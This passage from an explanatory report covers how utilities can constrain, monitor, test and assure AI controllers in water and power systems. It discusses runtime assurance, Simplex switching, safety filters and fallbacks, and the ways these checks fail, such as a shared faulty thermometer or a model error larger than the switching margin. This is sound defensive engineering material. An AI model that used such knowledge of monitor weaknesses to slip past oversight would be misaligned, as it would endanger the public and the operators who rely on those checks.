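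All four layers work as designed, but none stops the 0.6 mg/L target, and the town receives poorly disinfected water. Chlorine needs time to kill germs, so engineers multiply its concentration by the number of minutes it stays in contact with the water. Suppose today's cold water requires a product of 30 and spends 30 minutes in the contact tank. It needs 30 ÷ 30 = 1.0 mg/L of chlorine, and the works adds a 10% margin. In summer, warm water requires a product of only 15, so 0.5 mg/L is enough, and engineers have set the bottom of the range there. The 0.6 mg/L target is therefore within the range, and the analyser correctly reads 0.6 mg/L, which matches the target.

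A limit that changes with conditions would catch this error. Ordinary code could calculate the minimum from today's temperature and flow, get 1.0 mg/L and reject the advice. This check needs its own thermometer, however. If the AI advised 0.6 mg/L because a thermometer had stuck at a summer reading, a limit calculated from the same thermometer would be 0.5 mg/L and the advice would pass.

A utility could instead narrow the fixed range to 0.9–1.5 mg/L each winter. That is simpler, but the controller would block a justified increase to 1.8 mg/L after a contamination scare unless someone widened the range first. Either way, absurd errors are easy to stop, but catching the plausible errors that LLMs tend to make requires a check that uses current conditions.

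### Switching while recovery is still possible

Fixed limits also don't account for how long a plant needs to respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, so it is still within its limits, but it can no longer stop in time.

Runtime assurance deals with this by checking an untrusted controller while it runs and switching to a trusted one early enough. At each check:

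1. The untrusted controller, for example a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command could take the plant by the next check, allowing for the worst disturbance that engineers consider credible.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the command goes through.
4. If it could not, the trusted controller takes over immediately.
5. The untrusted controller gets control back only when the plant has a comfortable margin. Otherwise the two could keep alternating.

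Suppose a learned controller delays filling a town's water tank until electricity is cheap. The town uses at most 300 cubic metres an hour, the monitor checks the level every 10 minutes, and the backup pump takes 20 minutes to start. The monitor has to switch when

water above the minimum ≤ 300 × (10 + 20) ÷ 60 = 150 cubic metres

If it switched only at the minimum, the tank could lose another 100 cubic metres while the backup pump started. The rule works only if that pump starts and can deliver at least 300 cubic metres an hour.

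The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers safely on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers must design a new switching rule for each system, so a utility cannot simply buy one with the model.

The safeguard does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, and that controller may even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to verify the safeguard again when they change the untrusted controller. This would save a lot of work for a utility that retrains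 its model every few months, though it would still want some confidence in each new version.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested the idea on a small power network in an industry-standard simulator. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar installation, and the trusted controller was a conventional type that power engineers have long used. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. For the switching rule, the researchers derived a function h that is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever h is positive, the trusted controller can keep the voltage safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicted the value of h one step ahead for the proposed command and switched if

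predicted h − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

It also switched if the network came too close to the edge of the region in which that error estimate held.

In the simplest of three set-ups, the neural network brought the voltage close to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the trusted controller. Its commands never triggered a switch to the trusted controller in those runs. To test the monitor, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept pushing the voltage up. The monitor switched to the trusted controller at 492.1 volts on average, just below the limit of 494.4 and about three steps before a violation. The plant could therefore use the faster controller almost up to the limit.

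Such a narrow margin requires an accurate model of the plant. The average voltage difference between the switching rule's mathematical model and the simulator was at most 0.12%, while the margin at the moment of switching was 0.46%. On a real network with old records and drifting sensors, an error larger than the margin could delay the switch until it is too late. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model.

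Switching can also depend on how uncertain the AI is. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for a local electricity network that passes a decision to a conventional optimizer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that the optimizer handles a chosen share, such as 95%, of a set of known critical situations. The rule offers less protection against kinds of danger missing from that set, because the model may be wrong about them while its measured uncertainty is low. It makes more sense as an addition to physical limits than as a replacement.

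### Filtering one command at a time

A safety filter is a less drastic alternative to handing over control completely. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the ideal filter as one that replaces only the commands that would take the system out of the states from which it can stay safe.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, measured how much performance is lost when a filter limits an AI's choices. They simulated a year of operation for rooftop water tanks on 20 tall buildings, using real records of water use, electricity prices and carbon emissions. Each hour, a neural network chose how much water to pump into an 80-cubic-metre tank. The filter restricted its choice so that the total risk could never exceed that of a trusted controller by more than a set percentage. Risk grew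 with the square of the water level's distance from half-full and with the square of the energy used for pumping.

| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst risk score | Worst risk score, unfamiliar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller alone | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Neural network alone | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| Filtered, at most 40% more risk | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Filtered, at most 80% more risk | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

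On its own, the neural network cut the energy bill by 16% but tripled the worst risk score. The stricter filter kept about 40% of the saving and removed most of the added risk. The filter helped most when the researchers added large random changes to the demand, which were not part of the network's training. The network's worst score then rose to 11.00, while the filtered version's stayed close to the trusted controller's.

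However, the guarantee is relative to the trusted controller, so if that controller lets a tank run low, the filtered one may let it run somewhat lower. Yang and colleagues also tested another conventional controller, which used an accurate forecast of the next hour's demand. Its worst score was only 1.14, at almost the same energy cost as the trusted controller in the table. A building manager concerned mainly with safety would gain more from that controller than from any version of the AI.

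A filter also needs a safe action to substitute for a command it rejects. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a learned controller on a small simulated grid that had just lost a line. The controller kept the grid running for about 50 of 200 steps alone, and for 158 with a filter that vetoed commands predicted to overload a line. But the most heavily loaded line still reached 114% of its limit on average, likely in part because the filter replaced each vetoed command with no action at all. On a much larger grid, every version of the controller lasted all 200 steps, with or without the filter. The paper is an unfinished draft that describes its filter inconsistently, so its numbers deserve little weight, but taking no action is still a real problem when a line is already overloading.

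### A bright line for generative AI

Filters and monitors limit what an AI can do, but some engineers would also keep certain kinds of AI out of certain jobs. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation (ISA), proposes "bright-line criteria" for doing so. The briefing came from a working group of control-system suppliers, including ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, and is not an official ISA position. The criteria separate generative AI, such as LLMs, from other machine learning, and rank uses by how much damage the controlled system could do.

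| Criticality | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as safety-related nuclear systems | Guides the operator, with no autonomous action | May act autonomously |
| Middle | Recommends actions, and the operator decides | May act autonomously |
| Lowest | May take limited autonomous actions | May act fully autonomously |

Generative AI needs a human decision-maker, or "command broker", at both the highest and middle levels. In practice, the rules for it therefore change only at the lowest level, even though the briefing separates the highest level from the middle one.

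The argument for the line is that generative AI can respond differently to the same input and is too complex for engineers to verify by formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The briefing considers other machine learning testable because it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. This is a reasonable argument against letting an LLM operate breakers, but a much weaker one for trusting other machine learning. A deterministic load forecaster trained only on mild winters would give the same wrong forecast every time it received the same severe-cold data.

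In one of the briefing's fictional cases, a machine-learning forecast overstates how much power a charging station can safely draw. The operator follows the AI assistant's advice and sets the limit accordingly, and the station overloads its feeder, cutting off power to the surrounding area. This happens even though the forecast comes from the supposedly safer kind of AI and a human command broker makes the decision. The briefing concludes that software checks against live grid data could have prevented the failure.

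The most doubtful entry is at the highest level, where the briefing accepts machine learning in "advanced safety instrumented systems". Using a trained model there would sacrifice the main advantage of such a system, logic simple enough to check in full. Elsewhere, the briefing itself recommends restricting any AI that supports or controls safety-related nuclear applications. The suppliers also have a commercial interest in a limit that allows their machine-learning products.

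The briefing describes a more useful approach from older work on digital controls. When software grew too complex to verify, engineers constrained some very high-impact systems with a simple logic device that they could test completely. The complex equipment could operate freely within the limits that the device enforced. This approach suits any kind of AI, and it makes the proof of safety depend on the device, which engineers can check.

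### The case for closed-loop control

Human approval is too slow for some processes and can become a formality in others. If independent layers of protection limit the worst outcome, letting the AI act directly may be no more dangerous than requiring approval, and it can save energy.

Google's data-centre cooling is an early example. In 2016 the company began using AI to recommend cooling settings, which people then applied. Two years later, the AI was controlling the cooling directly (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, 2018). Every five minutes, according to Cooling Post, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and chose those that would use the least energy while satisfying a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checked the commands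 before carrying them out. The average energy saving was around 30%, according to Packt Hub's *Google gives artificial intelligence full control over cooling its data centers*. In later trials at two commercial sites, similar systems saved about 9% and 13% (*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, 2024).

A newer example with more dangerous materials is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The supplier, Yokogawa (2025), trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and then introduced them in three phases. It connected them through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Cook (2025) reports that the plant now uses 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity.

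These examples show that closed-loop AI can work in industry, and both owners kept conventional controls between the AI and the equipment. But the savings figures come largely from the companies involved, and none of these accounts includes how often a safeguard had to intervene. A utility would need that information to judge how much of the safety record is due to the AI and how much to the controls around it.

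A less flattering result comes from a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, where a learned controller ran a real heating network with two gas-fired generators, a boiler and heat storage. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, compared it with the factory's usual fixed rules:

| | Fixed rules | Learned controller |
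|---|---|---|
| Cost in simulation (90 days) | 8.8 cents/kWh | 7.2 cents/kWh |
| Cost in the real network (3 days) | 8.3 cents/kWh | 8.6 cents/kWh |
| Temperature shortfall in simulation | 1.1 °C | 0.9 °C |
| Temperature shortfall in the real network | 1.1 °C | 3.5 °C |

The learned controller was 18% cheaper in simulation but about 4% more expensive in reality, where it also supplied cooler water. Three days is a short trial, and the two real runs began from different conditions, so the 4% difference may mean little. The larger gap between the simulated and real results is harder to dismiss. It appeared even though the team had calibrated the simulator with real data, and its totals for gas and electricity came within 6% of measured values over two days.

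If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left the range of 45–85 °C during production, the local controller restored the fixed rules until the temperature recovered. This fallback made it reasonable to try an unproven controller on real equipment. But the target at the top of the tank was 70 °C, so the water could be well below target without triggering the fallback. As with the 0.6 mg/L of chlorine, the limit could prevent damage without ensuring good service.

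### What the protection costs

Every safety layer reduces the AI's performance. If a filter leaves only a small part of the AI's savings, a utility may do better to keep its conventional controller and avoid the extra equipment.

Trips also stop plants that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose a chlorine analyser has a 1% chance each day of giving a false reading low enough to trip the works. With one analyser, the works would stop needlessly three or four times a year. A common remedy is to install three and stop only when at least two agree. If p is the chance of a false reading, the chance of a needless trip is

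3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0003, or 0.03% a day

That is about one needless trip every nine years. The same arrangement also protects against one analyser failing to detect a real problem.

The calculation assumes that the analysers fail independently. If all three draw water through the same sample pipe, one blockage can affect them all. If a tenth of the false readings have a shared cause like this, the chance of a needless trip quadruples to about 0.12% a day, with most of it coming from the shared pipe. Adding a second pipe would reduce that risk, but a fourth analyser would barely change it. A shared sensor, power supply or network connection can defeat the separation between an AI and its safety system in the same way. Engineers have to trace each one back to its source, because even two readings on a screen may come from the same instrument.

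Shutting off the water is a poor fallback if it leaves hospitals without supply or firefighters without pressure. If the AI sets a bad chlorine target, a treatment plant could first return to the last accepted value, then switch to a conventional controller that doses in proportion to the flow, and then to manual dosing. It would shut the outlet only if the water were unsafe. Each step needs its own trigger and someone responsible for it.

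Fallbacks also deteriorate when nobody uses them. Lademann and colleagues note that industrial energy systems change continually as equipment ages and owners add components. Engineers may retrain the AI after such changes but leave the old controller's settings unchanged. After two years, the trusted controller could still be tuned for a pump that has been removed. Operators also lose practice, as the previous section explained.

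Staffing can be just as serious a limit. Suppose a network fault disconnects the AI from 30 pumping stations at once, and an operator needs 20 minutes to return each one to manual control. Two operators would need five hours to restore them all, and a tank with four hours of water would be empty by then. Conventional controllers that take over automatically at each station would avoid this delay. A utility can test them by disconnecting the AI for a day in mild weather, with extra staff present, and timing how long each station takes to settle. It should repeat the test after any major change to the pumps, and at least once with only the normal night shift on duty.

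## How can a utility test a model before and after it goes into service?

Protective layers limit the harm a bad model can do, but a utility still has to find out whether a model works well enough to use. The safest way is to test it in steps, each more realistic than the last, and to let it influence equipment only near the end.

A utility might use a model to forecast a substation's load for each hour of the next day. The substation's transformer can carry 40 MW. On about 20 hot evenings a year, customers need more than that, and a battery supplies the difference. Ordinary scheduling software uses the forecast to decide when to charge the battery and how much energy to hold back for the evening. If the transformer still carries too much current for too long, a separate relay disconnects it.

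### From a written purpose to a limited release

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing a model first on purpose-built infrastructure, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. They give no pass marks, so the figures in this example are illustrative.

The utility first writes down what the forecast is for and which errors it can tolerate. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous, because the software may empty the battery at lunchtime and have nothing left at seven in the evening. A forecast that is too high only loses the money the battery could have earned. The utility might therefore accept a forecast that is more than 2 MW too low on one hot evening in 20, and more than 4 MW too high on one evening in ten. It should set these limits before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can choose them to suit the model.

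| Step | Evidence that permits the next step | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Written limits on errors, and a current method to compare with | The current method already meets the limits |
| Offline test on past data | Errors within the limits on hot evenings as well as overall | Good averages but large misses in heat |
| Simulation | Plans keep the transformer below 40 MW, even with some data missing | An unsafe plan after one input fails |
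| Hardware in the loop | The real battery controller carries out each plan correctly | Wrong units, late commands, no fallback |
| Running alongside operators | A full summer of plans at least as good as the operators' own | An overload that the operators' plan would have avoided |
| Limited release | A season at one site without breaching a limit | Any breach, or frequent overrides by staff |

For the offline test, it is better to train the model on four years of data and test it on the fifth than to pick test days at random. Random selection may put the Tuesday and Thursday of a heatwave in the training data and the Wednesday in the test, and forecasting that Wednesday is much easier than forecasting a new heatwave. The test should also use the weather forecasts that staff had each morning, because the model will not have that evening's measured temperature in service.

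In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the battery's real controller to a simulated grid. They may find that the software sends values in kilowatts to a controller that works in megawatts, or that the controller keeps following yesterday's plan when the link fails. Deliberate disconnection can also reveal dependencies that nobody knew about. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

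The model then runs alongside the operators without affecting the battery, an arrangement often called shadow mode. Each morning it produces a plan from live data, while the operators keep using the old method. They should not see the model's plan, because it could influence their own and spoil the comparison. Shadow mode cannot show how the model performs when its decisions affect its inputs. Once the battery follows the model's plans, its charging changes the load that the substation's meters record, and those records become the model's next inputs.

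For the limited release, the utility could let the model schedule half of the battery at one substation in autumn and keep the other half in reserve. If something goes wrong, engineers return the model to the earliest step that the fault affects. They would repeat the hardware test after a mistake in the units, but if they retrain the model, they must repeat every step from the offline test onwards.

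### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the model gets through its first summer, with 20 hot evenings, without a failure. A model that fails with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent trials in a row. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 20 hot evenings without a failure, the utility can be 95% confident only that the model fails on fewer than about one hot evening in seven. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 hot evenings without a failure, or 150 summers at 20 a summer. If the model failed once, the utility would need about 4,700 evenings in total.

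IEC 61508, the main international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has separate bands of failure probabilities for functions that act only occasionally and for those that work often or continuously. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels an overview of system design risk analysis* lists the probabilities for each level, and Ladkin and Littlewood calculate how much failure-free operation would support them. The table gives the upper end of each band and the failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence.

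| Level | Failures per use, below | Clean uses | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

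*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that there is no SIL 0. Even the least demanding safety function must therefore fail less than once in ten uses. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) says that an image classifier in a safety-critical system has a maximum permitted failure rate, like any other component. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that LLMs should almost certainly not make safety decisions in OT.

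The battery's forecast does not have to meet any of these levels as long as the relay protects the transformer. If the forecast fails on one hot evening in 20, the utility can expect about one overload a year. If the relay fails to act in one overload out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 1,000 years. Three summers without a forecast failure (60 hot evenings) would give the utility enough evidence that the forecast fails no more than one time in 20, and it can test the relay as often as it likes.

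Even these modest figures assume more than a utility can usually show:

- **Rare events.** Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They give the example of software that a particular combination of inputs switches into a maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. It could run for years at one plant without failing, then fail repeatedly at another that occasionally sends that combination. For the forecaster, 3,000 ordinary evenings say very little about the first evening at 42 °C.
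- **Dependent trials.** Hot evenings come in groups. If the summer's 20 hot evenings belonged to four heatwaves, and the model tends to get a whole heatwave right or wrong, the utility has closer to four trials than 20. The upper bound then rises from 14% to 53%.
- **Unnoticed failures.** The calculation requires staff to detect every failure. If they notice only half of an assistant's wrong answers, 3,000 answers without a known error support a rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000.
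- **Updates.** A clean record belongs to the version that earned it. If a vendor replaces the model every three months, no version will ever complete a full year.

Running the same software at a hundred substations would accumulate 300,000 hours in about four months, but those hours would help less than they seem to, because they would all fall in the same season and perhaps under the same weather. Simulation can produce 3,000 hot evenings overnight, but the result depends on the simulator. In Darmstadt, for example, the learned controller was cheaper than fixed rules only in simulation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a method for obtaining conservative confidence in a failure bound without assuming independent trials, but its examples still use roughly 10,000 to 100,000 test demands.

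It is easier to collect a large test sample from LLM assistants that answer many routine questions. At 200 requests a day, an assistant would handle 3,000 in 15 days. But if an engineer needs ten minutes to verify each answer, checking them all would take 500 hours.

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace simple relays in safety systems. Lundteigen (2026) recalls in *Functional Safety* that many worried about software faults that could stay hidden until particular conditions triggered them. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, addressed this partly through rules for specifying, writing and checking software, because reliability figures do not always capture such faults. A trained model is harder to fit into that approach, since nobody writes the rules it follows. Ladkin and Littlewood also think developers rely on the approach too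 heavily. They believe that demonstrating the reliability of the software itself should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done it adequately.

### Putting an honest margin around a forecast

A forecasting model will always make errors, so the utility also needs to know how large they are likely to be. Split conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around each forecast, and it works with any model, including one that nobody can explain.

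1. Collect the model's errors on 99 past evenings that engineers did not use for training.
2. Ignore the signs and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2.1 MW.
4. Add and subtract it from each new forecast. A forecast of 39 MW becomes a range of 36.9 to 41.1 MW.

The top of the range is 1.1 MW above the transformer's limit, so the software should reserve enough energy to supply at least that much through the evening peak.

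The reasoning behind the 90th error is short. Tomorrow's error will join the 99 old ones to make 100. If it is equally likely to take any place in the order, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than the 90th of the old errors. In general, with m past errors and an accepted miss rate of α, the margin is the error with rank

k = (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

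Higher coverage needs more data. With 99 errors, 99% coverage already requires the largest of them, and 99.9% coverage requires at least 999.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption. Suppose an electric bus depot opens near the substation and makes the load harder to predict, so that typical errors grow by half. If the errors follow a bell curve, the old margin of 2.1 MW now covers about 73% of evenings, although the display still shows 90%.

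Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, tested the method on the day-ahead load forecasts that New York's grid operator publishes. They recalculated the margin every day from recent errors, which already allows for some drift. With two years of errors for calibration, their 90% ranges contained the actual load in 89.5% of 111,010 hours between 2014 and August 2026, and were 1,017 MW wide on average. However, coverage was only 83.3% in 2016, compared with 93.4% in 2019. An operator in 2016 would have seen about two-thirds more misses than the 10% expected from a 90% range.

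**Adaptive conformal inference** corrects the margin as it goes. After each forecast, it updates the miss rate that it uses to choose the margin:

new α = old α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the actual load fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.02, one miss lowers α from 10% to 8.2%, so the margin moves from the 90th error to the 92nd. Each hit raises α by 0.2 percentage points, so nine hits cancel one miss. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), the method controls long-run coverage for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not.

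Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, compared fixed and adaptive margins on public data, with a deliberately simple forecaster and a target of 90%:

| Data | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin | Increase in average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly output of US electric and gas utilities | 82.7% | 88.5% | 29% |
| Weekly US gasoline prices | 56.2% | 88.2% | 46% |
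| Daily German electricity use | 88.6% | 89.7% | 12% |

Where the fixed margins had failed, the adaptive ones came much closer to the target, mainly by becoming wider. A wider margin means the battery holds back more energy and earns less. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) introduced a newer method, Conformal PID, which borrows its feedback rule from industrial controllers, and tested it on electricity demand in New South Wales. On German electricity use, Conformal PID combined with a forecast of the errors themselves did better than the adaptive margins, covering 89.6% with ranges 17% narrower. It did not show that advantage on the other series. In a wider test on nine series, with slower adjustment, adaptive conformal inference covered only 82.3% on average and plain Conformal PID 88.2%.

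All these percentages are averages, so a margin can meet them and still be too small on the evenings that matter most to a utility. If only five of the 99 past evenings were hot, their errors could all be among the nine largest, and the margin would have been too small on all five. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024), which used electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, notes the same limit on its own guarantee. The guarantee applies over the long run, not to the conditions on the day of a particular decision.

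Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested forecasts of day-ahead power prices in Great Britain. A standard benchmark model's 90% ranges contained the actual price in 89.3% of all hours, but in only 6% of the hours when the price exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour. A neural network's ranges contained it in 12% of those expensive hours. Conformal correction fixed overall coverage but raised coverage in the expensive hours only to 19%, because it applied the same adjustment to every hour and used no information about when prices would spike.

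Combining the neural network and the benchmark with a third model raised coverage of the expensive hours to 65%, without widening the ranges on average. The third model, a type of decision-tree forest, builds its forecasts from prices that have occurred, so they can include past spikes but cannot exceed the highest price in its training data. This result comes from prices rather than loads, and expensive hours are few (52 in 2025), but the lesson also applies to the substation. The utility should calculate coverage separately for hot evenings, and if it is poor there, a better forecast will help more than another correction to the margin.

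### Noticing when the model has gone stale

Drift can be sudden, as when France locked down in March 2020 and forecasting models that relied on the calendar and the weather missed the break in demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes models that cut the errors significantly by continually adjusting to recent data. It also uses Italy's earlier lockdown to anticipate how French demand would change. A utility expecting a new kind of load may likewise learn from a neighbour that has already connected it.

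Gradual drift is harder to spot, but a running total of the errors can help. Suppose the forecaster's average evening error was 1.0 MW in testing. Each day the software adds the latest error minus 1.2 MW to the total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm at 4 MW. A single 3 MW error adds only 1.8 MW, and the total falls again once errors return to normal. If the average error rises to 1.6 MW, the total grows by about 0.4 MW a day and the alarm comes after about ten days. The utility can choose the amount subtracted and the alarm level by running the rule on past years and counting the false alarms.

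A utility can detect drift from a model's errors only after they occur, so it should also monitor the inputs. If the hottest day in the training data was 38 °C and tomorrow's forecast is 41 °C, the software can ignore the model and keep the battery full for the evening. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds like this for returning to non-AI systems.

A fault detector needs different monitoring from a load forecast. The next day's meter readings show whether a forecast was right, but a transformer that the detector passed as healthy may not fail for years. Staff can track the number of alarms per week and inspect a few unflagged transformers each month.

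A drift alarm does not show whether the load has changed, a sensor has failed, or somebody has altered the software that prepares the data. Retraining is the right response only if the load has changed. If a thermometer reads five degrees too low and the utility retrains on its readings, the new model learns to compensate for the fault, and its forecasts become wrong once a technician replaces the thermometer. Automatic retraining makes this mistake easy. Some retraining is still unavoidable, and ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the grid keeps changing.

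Finding the cause of a problem requires good logs. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to record timestamped inputs and outputs, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs so that its actions aren't confused with those of a person or another machine. The logs should also record the model's version. Engineers can then replay an evening when something went wrong, and test a proposed new version on last summer's inputs before connecting it to the battery.

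### When the vendor changes the model

For a forecasting model, a version consists of the trained model, its training data and the code that prepares its inputs. For an LLM assistant, it also includes the prompt, the settings, the document collection and the search software. Changing any of these can change the output and may require adjustments to another part, as happened with the document search in the nuclear exam study.

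A utility that uses an LLM over the internet may not control when the model changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that require vendors to give explicit details of AI features, disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let the operator disable certain features. It would also be sensible to require advance notice of updates and the right to keep the old version until the new one passes the utility's tests.

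Tests of an updated model should compare it with the old version question by question. Suppose an assistant answered 180 of 200 saved questions correctly, and the update answers 184. The update may have corrected 14 answers and broken ten that used to be right. If one of those ten is the rated limit of a heavily loaded line, the utility may reasonably refuse the update. The utility also needs some new questions for each test, because if staff keep adjusting the prompt to suit the same 200, the system will eventually do well on little else.

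A utility should ask each test question more than once because an LLM's answers vary. An assistant that gives a wrong line limit in 10% of attempts passes a single test 90% of the time, ten in a row 35% of the time and 30 in a row only 4% of the time, in keeping with the 3/n rule. Repeating a question shows how stable its answer is but gives much less information about other questions, so 100 questions asked 30 times each are not 3,000 independent trials. Some of the repeats should vary the wording, because staff will phrase the same question differently. For questions where a wrong answer could damage equipment, the utility should look at the worst of the 30 answers, not the average.

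### Making the case that a system is safe enough

The utility can then write an assurance case, a single document that explains why its test reports, simulator runs and relay records justify using the model. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument that a system meets its safety goals in its intended context. A short one for the battery might claim that, at temperatures up to 38 °C, version 3 of the forecaster will not lead to transformer damage. The argument is that damage would require a forecast that is far too low, a battery reserve too small to make up the difference, and a relay that fails to act.

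| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is rarely more than 2 MW too low | Results from last summer's 20 hot evenings | They came from only four heatwaves |
| The reserve covers ordinary misses | Simulations of the battery | The battery holds less energy as it ages |
| The relay disconnects an overloaded transformer | Test records, and drawings that show a separate sensor | A technician changed the relay's settings after the test |

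A defeater is a doubt that would weaken the argument if it proved right. The case would look more convincing without the last column, but it would be less useful.

Critics object that a team trying to show that its own system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that building a safety case is a form of motivated reasoning, open to confirmation bias, overconfidence and groupthink. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft as an example of confirmation bias. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, after decades of flying.

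The main response is to make the search for defeaters a formal part of the work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters* quotes the computer scientist John Rushby and colleagues, who suggest that a systematic search may "counteract the influence of confirmation bias". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lets developers argue as strongly as they can for safety, then balances their argument with a separate negative case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why the team raised each doubt and why it dismissed any. Reviewers can then check the dismissals, where a biased team would do the most damage. The paper also warns that a numerical confidence score can create an illusion of rigour.

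These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters* concedes that finding defeaters takes a lot of work and depends on the judgement of analysts, who are prone to the same bias. *CoDefeater* explores whether LLMs can help by suggesting doubts that analysts have missed. A utility could also give the task to an engineer from another department and allow that engineer to delay the release. The engineer would have less reason to want the project to succeed, and might ask questions the project team had not, such as when anyone last measured the battery's capacity.

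Cases for machine learning also go out of date quickly. *E-LENS* (2025) notes that they need continual updates as data and performance change. The battery's case covers version 3 at temperatures up to 38 °C, so it doesn't cover a new version or a hotter summer. The utility should also reopen the case when the bus depot connects to the substation, even though the software hasn't changed.

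## What do regulators and standards bodies ask of utilities?

Most of what public bodies have published on AI in critical infrastructure is voluntary guidance. The binding rules mostly concern results, such as keeping a power line within its limit, and they apply whether a person or a model caused the breach. Only a few binding measures address AI itself. New York has ordered its utilities to report how they use AI, and the EU's AI Act will impose duties on some AI systems used in infrastructure from December 2027.

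### The joint guidance on operational technology

The most detailed advice for control systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which Australia's cyber security centre co-wrote and seven other agencies joined, including those of Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Learn how it can fail, train staff and agree who is responsible for what.
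2. **Consider whether AI suits the job.** Check first whether an established technology would do.
3. **Set up governance and assurance.** Involve senior managers, test the system and audit it.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Monitor the AI and plan how to bypass or replace it.

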